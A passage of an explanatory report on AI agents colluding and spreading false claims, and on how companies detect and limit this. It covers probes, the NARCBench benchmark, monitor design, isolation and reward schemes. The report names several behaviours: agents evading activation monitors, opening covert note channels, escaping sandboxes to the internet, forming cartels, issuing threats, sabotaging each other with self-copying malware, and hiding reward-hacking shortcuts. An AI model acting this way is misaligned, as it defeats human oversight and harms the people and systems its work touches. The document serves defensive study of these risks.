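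A threshold that works in one market may fail in another. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) found that rigging distorted bids in a similar way in 12 of 13 markets, but each screen's normal level varied, even within one country. Honest bids in a rigged tender also blurred the pattern, which made the cartel harder to detect.

Screens based on variation suit sealed bids better than public prices, because sellers who can see each other's prices may match them without colluding.

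### Shared models and shared information

Agents that have never communicated can still make choices that depend on each other. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions. They gave each model three different prompts and ran 200 rounds. They then removed the part of each bid that was predictable from the order's public features and compared what was left.

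The residuals of two agents based on the same model had an average correlation of 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078), compared with 0.0001 for agents based on different models. The same-model correlation is small, but after about 1,400 auctions, a standard test at the 5% level would flag such a pair about half the time, even though neither agent had colluded.

Shared information has a similar effect if the investigator overlooks it. When Xu and colleagues used only two of the six features the agents could see, the correlation rose to 0.110 for agents with the same model and 0.023 for agents with different models. When the researchers included all six, the correlation for agents with different models fell to zero, so those agents had only been responding to the same facts.

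The problem can be much larger in real markets. On the Ethereum blockchain, companies assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have theirs added next. Xu and colleagues analysed 77,684 of these bids from 39 bidders over 24 days. Many pairs of bidders with no known conspiracy were so strongly correlated that a test would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81 to keep its false-alarm rate at 5%. More data barely lowered the threshold, because the correlations were not due to chance.

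That range leaves out pairs known to share an operator, which may legally run several bidders. Five such pairs had correlations of up to 0.992, so a test for conspiracy would flag them first. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to tell conspiracy from shared ownership. Treating 40 bidders as 23 operators more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration. These bidders weren't language models, so the figures show how strong innocent correlation can be but don't measure it among AI agents.

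A company that controls its agents can test for collusion by replacing one agent with a fresh copy that has had no contact with its partner. If the copy's choices still match the partner's, the match isn't evidence of an arrangement between the original two agents. A regulator usually can't run this experiment.

### How a linear probe works

A model's internal activity may reveal collusion before the agents do anything suspicious. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict one property, such as whether the agent is colluding.

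To build a probe, researchers collect activations from agents they know to be colluding and from honest ones. They rescale each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds weights that give colluders a high score and honest agents a low one. An agent's score is

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

where the z's are its m activations and the w's are the weights. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 0.8 and −0.6. An agent with activations of 2 and −1 scores 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, and one with −0.5 and 0.5 scores −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7. If the threshold is 1, the probe flags only the first agent. A real model has thousands of activations at each step, but the calculation is the same.

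### NARCBench

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* applies probes to whole groups of agents. Its benchmark, NARCBench, has three sets of tasks. In the first, a committee of four agents votes on one of 50 questions, from medicine to military affairs, and two members have secret instructions to push through a particular option. The second covers six kinds of collusion, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. In the third, one agent counts cards at blackjack and signals to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code the two have just invented.

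The researchers trained a probe on the committee votes alone and tried five ways of combining the four agents' results. If the agents score 2.2, 1.8, −0.4 and −0.6, one method takes the highest score, 2.2. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 2.0 − (−0.5) = 2.5. This method assumes that exactly two agents are colluding. A third measures how similar the agents' activations are instead of using the scores, since hidden signals might change how agents represent the same conversation. The other two methods train a second classifier, either on summaries of the scores or on all the agents' activations.

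The table shows the AUROC of the best method for each model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect. GPT-OSS produced usable examples of only three of the six unfamiliar kinds of collusion, so its figure covers those three.

| Model | Committee votes | Unfamiliar kinds of collusion | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
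| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 (three kinds only) | 0.99 |

In the blackjack games, reading the conversation did not help detect collusion. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every game as collusion, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026).

The table somewhat overstates performance because it gives the best of five methods, chosen after the results were known. On GPT-OSS, comparing activations scored 0.99 at blackjack, but the gap between high and low scores did worse than guessing, at 0.40. On the unfamiliar tasks with Qwen, the gap scored 0.88 and comparing activations scored 0.48. A company wouldn't know in advance which method to trust. Even with Llama, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion on unfamiliar tasks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

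The probes did worse on collusion that nobody had requested. In a simulation by other researchers, pairs of agents reviewed each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending enough information to check it properly. They sometimes approved the work anyway. Three of the five methods identified these cases no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Some of these approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion, so it isn't clear which ones a detector should have flagged.

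### Collusion or the instruction to collude?

In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested for this problem by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe trained as in NARCBench could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

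Mohsin and Rahman then included refusers in the training data, and the AUROC rose to 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained a note that they had declined, which the probe could have used. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages and ran the agents' public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The altered input was unlike anything in the probe's training data, which may explain part of the fall.

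The agents' activations do seem to contain some information about the decision to collude itself. The researchers gave agents identical prompts, let each choose whether to collude, and trained another probe on their choices. It reached 0.73 on the test with the instructions removed. In normal use, a version trained on extra honest examples caught 45% of collusion attempts before the committee voted, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Probes also responded to agents that had acquired a collusive goal through training and had no instruction to collude in their prompts.

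An alarm from a probe like NARCBench's is therefore better evidence that an agent has received a harmful instruction than that it is following one. The alarm could still be useful, for example if an outsider has planted the instruction in a web page. The company would need to remove the instruction, but it shouldn't assume that the agent had obeyed it.

Agents can also make detection harder if they know about the probe. In another of Mohsin and Rahman's tests, detection fell from 87% to 71% when agents knew that a monitor was reading their internal state, and to 55% when colluders also had instructions to evade it. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss. Nobody had trained these agents to evade the probe, and such training might be more effective than instructions.

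Group detection has a more basic limit, since it requires the activations of every agent. A company can read these if it runs open-weight models on its own computers, and a developer can read those of its own models. But if the coder and the reviewer run on closed models from two developers, each developer can read the activations of only its own model, and the company can read neither model's. Competing companies will rarely give each other this access. They could instead share only the probes' scores, but scores from different models may not be comparable.

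### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company monitors a million conversations between agents, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) involve collusion. Its detector catches 99% of the collusive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It then flags 990 collusive conversations and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged conversations involve collusion.

In general, if p is the share of conversations that involve collusion, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

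pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to the same million conversations, using detection rates from the experiments.

| Detector | Real cases flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (99% caught, 1% false alarms) | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| NARCBench's best method, unfamiliar tasks, Llama (38%, 1%) | 380 | 9,990 | 4% |
| Mohsin and Rahman's probe trained on choices (45%, 1%) | 450 | 9,990 | 4% |
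| The same probe with a stricter threshold (24%, 0.1%) | 240 | 999 | 19% |

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of collusion. A company that automatically shut down every flagged agent in the first example would be wrong ten times for each time it was right. Investigating the 10,980 alarms at 10 minutes each would take a person 1,830 hours, about a year of full-time work. A stricter threshold reduces this work but misses more collusion, as the last row shows.

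A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose the company checks the 10,980 flagged conversations with another detector with the same error rates. It would flag about 980 of the real cases and 100 of the honest ones, so 91% of the remaining alarms would be real. But if the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 honest conversations would remain, and only 16% of the alarms would be real.

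Two probes trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, as would two text monitors based on one model. A probe and a test of outcomes should have fewer mistakes in common, because an unusual prompt might trigger the probe without affecting whether the reviewer approves faulty code. But counting only the cases that both detectors flag misses much of the collusion when each is weak. If two independent detectors each catch 40% of collusion cases, both will flag only 16% of them.

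The company can also concentrate on conversations where collusion is more likely. If 1% of the conversations involved collusion instead of 0.1%, half of the first detector's alarms would be real. The company could start with pairs of agents that have something to gain from colluding, or with code that the reviewer approved but later tests found faulty. Nobody knows how often deployed agents collude, so the company would have to estimate the rate by investigating a random sample of conversations, including some that no detector had flagged.

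## What makes harmful spread and collusion less likely?

Companies can make harmful spread and collusion less likely by removing routes between agents, recording where claims come from, checking work with a different model, and not rewarding agents for hiding each other's faults. OpenAI has closed many routes between its agents since July 2026, though this has had considerable drawbacks. Support for the other measures comes mostly from small experiments and argument. Nearly all of these measures make it harder for agents to help one another.

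### Removing routes between agents

Removing links between agents makes it harder for a false claim to sustain itself, as in the network model of spread, and harder for agents to arrange collusion. But a company also has to find the unintended routes between them, such as the code repository that the two coders on the payment page share.

OpenAI's first repairs were too narrow. On 5 and 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, staff removed the login credentials that agents shared on the package server, blocked the server's known weak points and limited the requests agents could send. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave notes there. Under its later plan, OpenAI uses several barriers because any one of them may fail. Risky code runs in a separate virtual machine, two independent sets of network controls limit what it can reach, and further controls should stop the code from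 changing those limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

The August plan still let some agents use a service that supplies stored web pages. In May, agents had used such a service to create a repository on Hugging Face, so this exception could become a channel. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in October to end internet access during frontier model training.

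Isolation has not prevented every escape. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, OpenAI disclosed in September that agents had reached the public internet without permission for the first time since it took measures to prevent this. In OpenAI's tests, two separated agents also communicated through shared hardware. These cases don't show how much the measures helped, because judging that would also require knowing how many escapes were attempted.

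### Watching the routes that remain

Some services have to stay shared, so companies also need to record and check what passes through them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Simple detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

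If staff took an hour to stop them, agents could exchange about 600 messages and files at July's average rate of about 10 a minute. OpenAI is therefore working on ways to end evaluations automatically if staff don't respond.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In an interview summarised by *Media Monitor*, chief research officer Mark Chen said OpenAI had moved 5 to 10% of its computing resources out of training. By November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

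A company can also limit what a message can authorise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, warns that agents tend to assume other agents' requests have been approved. The risk is greatest where nobody checks each request against what the principal allowed. If an agent creates helpers, they should generally receive only some of its permissions. OpenAI is also using training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

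### Recording where a claim came from

A record of sources helps an agent distinguish three independent confirmations from one claim repeated three times. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* proposes building such a record into groups of agents. The University of Liverpool researchers use "belief" to mean any evidence-based commitment that guides an agent's later actions, and they don't claim that models believe things as people do.

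Their system would store these commitments outside the model, as a network of linked claims. To change one, an agent would propose an update. A filter would limit or reject updates that rest on weak evidence but respond strongly to cues that exploit a reader's weaknesses, which might include flattery or false urgency. Someone could later look up what changed, what evidence supported the change and how reliable the source was.

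For the false claim about euros on the payment page, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Added by | Based on | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service expects euros | First coder | No source given | None |
| The refund routine uses euros | Second coder | First coder's entry | None |
| The project notes specify euros | Planner | First coder's entry | None |

The reviewer could see that all three entries come from one unchecked statement, so they should count once. If someone corrected the first entry late, the company could also use the record to find the routine and the notes that depend on it.

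The Liverpool design is a proposal, and existing tests cover only parts of it. In the simulations for *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a reader that allowed for shared sources stayed close to the right level of confidence. Becker and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning about an unreliable source made misinformed groups more accurate. Neither result shows that agents would keep honest or complete records of their reasons. The software that delivers messages could log the sender and the file automatically, which would be more reliable than asking the agent. But it couldn't log why the agent found a message convincing.

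The Liverpool researchers expect problems with linking claims to evidence, wrongly rejected updates, large groups and misuse. Stored memories need similar care because they outlast the conversation that produced them. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, recommend controlling who can write to an agent's memory, checking what the agent retrieves from it, and recording where each item came from.

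### Using a different model as the checker

A checker from another model family may catch faults that the worker's own model tends to miss. Anderson notes that developers usually run monitors on a different model, but rarely on one from a different family.

Suppose a checker overlooks 20% of the faults it is able to recognise, and all of those in a blind spot it shares with the worker. If s is the share of faults in that blind spot, the checker misses

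s + 0.2(1 − s)

of all faults. A copy of the worker with s at 0.5 would miss 60%. A different model with s at 0.1 would miss 28%. These values of s are invented, and Anderson's recommendation rests on an argument rather than a measurement of the benefit.

The measured benefits of using different models concern narrower problems. In tests by Tailor and colleagues, different models often failed to read each other's hidden messages. Traits hidden in unrelated data did not pass between models built on different base models. In auctions, the unexplained parts of bids were slightly correlated between agents on the same model and almost uncorrelated between agents on different ones.

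Models from different developers still make some of the same mistakes. Nearly all the models that Hashemi and colleagues tested followed the crowd when choosing songs, and sellers running on a mix of models sometimes kept prices as high as sellers all running on the same one. Adding a second model family therefore seems to help most against quirks of one model, such as a private code, and least against habits that most models have learned, such as deferring to a consensus. The Australian report attributes this deference to training models to be agreeable. It also counts a shared prompt as a source of common blind spots, so changing the model but keeping the old instructions removes only part of the problem.

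A company could measure the benefit of using a second model family by having a model from each family produce work and check both sets. If each model misses more of its own faults than of the other's, shared blind spots matter. If one model is better at checking both sets, the company has found a better checker. Using a second family means paying another supplier and letting it handle the company's data. An AI developer may have to rely on a competitor's model to monitor its own models.

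### Rewards for groups of agents

Developers who train agents in groups have to decide whose success each agent is rewarded for, and each choice makes a different failure more likely. Suppose three agents work side by side. The table shows how four actions by the first agent would change its reward under three schemes. Under the relative scheme, an agent's reward is its own result minus the average result of the other two.

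| First agent's action | Effect on results | Joint reward (group total) | Competitive reward (own result) | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the second agent | First −1, second +3 | +2 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Reports the second agent's cheating | Second −4 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| Sabotages the second agent | First −1, second −4 | −5 | −1 | +1 |
| Fixes prices with both others | Each +2 | +6 | +2 | 0 |

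Under the competitive reward, an agent gains by joining a cartel and has no reason to help others or report cheating. A joint reward gives agents a reason to help each other, but also a reason to stay silent about another agent's cheating. A relative reward encourages reporting and removes the gain from that cartel, but it also rewards sabotage. A separate reward for reports that later checks confirm could offset the joint reward's incentive to stay silent.

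The evidence on joint training comes mainly from OpenAI. In its training records, OpenAI found rare cases in which agents cooperated through improvised channels. An agent first left a note in shared storage, for example as a reminder to itself or to test a system. Some agents that found such notes inferred that other agents were present and began to cooperate. Training then reinforced this cooperation. Anderson adds that agents working under limits on text and turns have a reason to write more tersely, which may make their messages harder to monitor.

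Anderson predicts free-riding and false claims of credit under relative rewards. Agents doing research in a shared code repository might also obscure their best work so that others can't build on it. These predictions fit the incentives in the table.

Competitive training may have contributed to Claude forming cartels and making threats in business simulations, but a later model still fixed prices after Anthropic had dropped the training it suspected of contributing. Agents can also come into conflict without being trained to compete. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents sharing a codebase were told to convert it to different programming languages. They often tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-copying malware.

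### When penalties teach concealment

A penalty for visible collusion can make hidden collusion the most rewarding choice. In an earlier example, two agents earned 10 points for honest work and 14 for collusion, and lost 8 if a monitor caught them. Suppose the monitor always catches open collusion but catches hidden collusion only 10% of the time. If the developer raises the penalty to 30, open collusion earns 14 − 30 = −16. Hidden collusion still earns an average of 14 − 3 = 11, which is more than honest work, so training would favour concealment.

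The penalty would have to exceed 40 to deter hidden collusion. The developer could instead reduce what collusion earns, for instance by testing the finished code so that a false approval brings no reward. If collusion then earned 9 points, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if nobody noticed it.

Anderson therefore argues that adding another AI grader won't solve the problem as long as the bad behaviour still earns a high reward. Agents might learn to misbehave more subtly or collude to hide the behaviour from the grader. Similarly, when Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning, the model stopped mentioning many of its shortcuts but kept taking them. A monitor is likely to stay informative for longer if developers use its alarms to find and fix the cause than if each alarm directly lowers the agent's reward.

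In OpenAI's case, one cause was that agents kept working on tasks they couldn't solve. Agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI is now extending its use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders give agents a way to succeed without cheating, but they could also teach agents to give up early. Avoiding that would require identifying which tasks are impossible, and a task that no model has solved may still be solvable.

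### One organisation or several

What a company can do depends on who controls the other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three settings. The last row of this table applies the paper's distinction to message logs.

| | One organisation | Several organisations with agreed rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs the agents | One organisation governs all of them | Each governs its own under shared rules | No central authority |
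| Basis for trust | Known origin | The shared arrangement | Verification, or no trust |
| Who can log messages | The organisation | The participants, if the rules provide for it | Each party, on its own side |

A company that runs all the agents on its payment page can change their models, their permissions and the links between them. If a supplier's agent joins the work, the company can change only its own side and has to negotiate the rest with the supplier. Companies may not notice when they no longer control every agent. For example, a service designed for human customers becomes a multi-agent system when a customer sends an agent to use it, and the company doesn't control that agent.

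The Australian report recommends extending some practices from human organisations to agents, such as keeping audit trails and preventing one actor from both starting and approving an important action. Other practices work poorly for agents, because agents can act faster than a supervisor can intervene, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent that exists for only one task. The report also recommends making an identifiable party accountable for each agent. This matters most when agents from different organisations interact, because each organisation could otherwise blame the other's agent for a failure.

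### Tests, reports and investigations

Testing AI agents in groups before release can reveal failures that tests of single agents miss. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. A useful test could give a group an impossible task and an unofficial place to leave notes, have one member make a false claim, and compare the results with those of single agents. It could also record whether any agent alerts a human, since none did in July.

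The number of possible groups limits such testing. With three models and four roles, a company can form 3⁴ = 81 groups. Three topologies raise that to 243 combinations, and testing each one 50 times would take 12,150 runs. A company can test only the groups it plans to use, but it can't test against every agent that its own agents may meet on the open internet.

Incident reports warn people when a company's own tests have failed to protect them. According to *Media Monitor*, the Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system. Such a delay makes it harder for the victim to limit the damage and for other developers to look for the same behaviour. Early reports will contain more mistakes, so a developer could send a short notice first and correct it later.

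Outside investigators can check a developer's account if they have enough access. The team from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI and a limited scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes a longer arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documents would naturally include group tests, since OpenAI's agents began using a message board during training.

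### What the restrictions cost

Agents use the same channels to collude and to correct each other. If the two coders can't exchange messages, neither can propose hiding a fault, but the second coder also can't tell the first that the payment service expects cents. A filter that rejects poorly supported updates, like the one in the Liverpool proposal, could also reject an update from the only agent that has the decisive fact.

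Suppose a direct channel between the coders lets them catch a $500 mistake in one job out of 50, which saves an average of $10 per job. Suppose it also enables a $50,000 fraud in one job out of 10,000, which costs an average of $5 per job. The channel is then worth $5 per job. If monitoring costs $1 per job and prevents half the fraud, a monitored channel is worth $6.50. Closing the channel would be better than leaving it unmonitored only if fraud were more than twice as common as assumed here, and companies rarely know how common it is.

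Training has a similar trade-off. Anderson warns that agents that hold firmly to their own goal may resist a harmful group, but may also take extreme action to finish the task or resist correction by people. Agents trained to ignore their peers would have ignored the recruiters in July, but also the agent whose veto stopped another from emailing the owner of a private dataset.

A company could treat these two kinds of message differently. A peer's message could make an agent pause, check a claim or ask a human, but could never grant a permission that the agent's principal had withheld. Under this rule, the "GO" that restarted one agent's attack on Hugging Face would have had no authority, while the veto would still have worked. A faulty or hostile agent could abuse the rule by objecting to everything, so the company would also need a quick way for a human to overrule objections.
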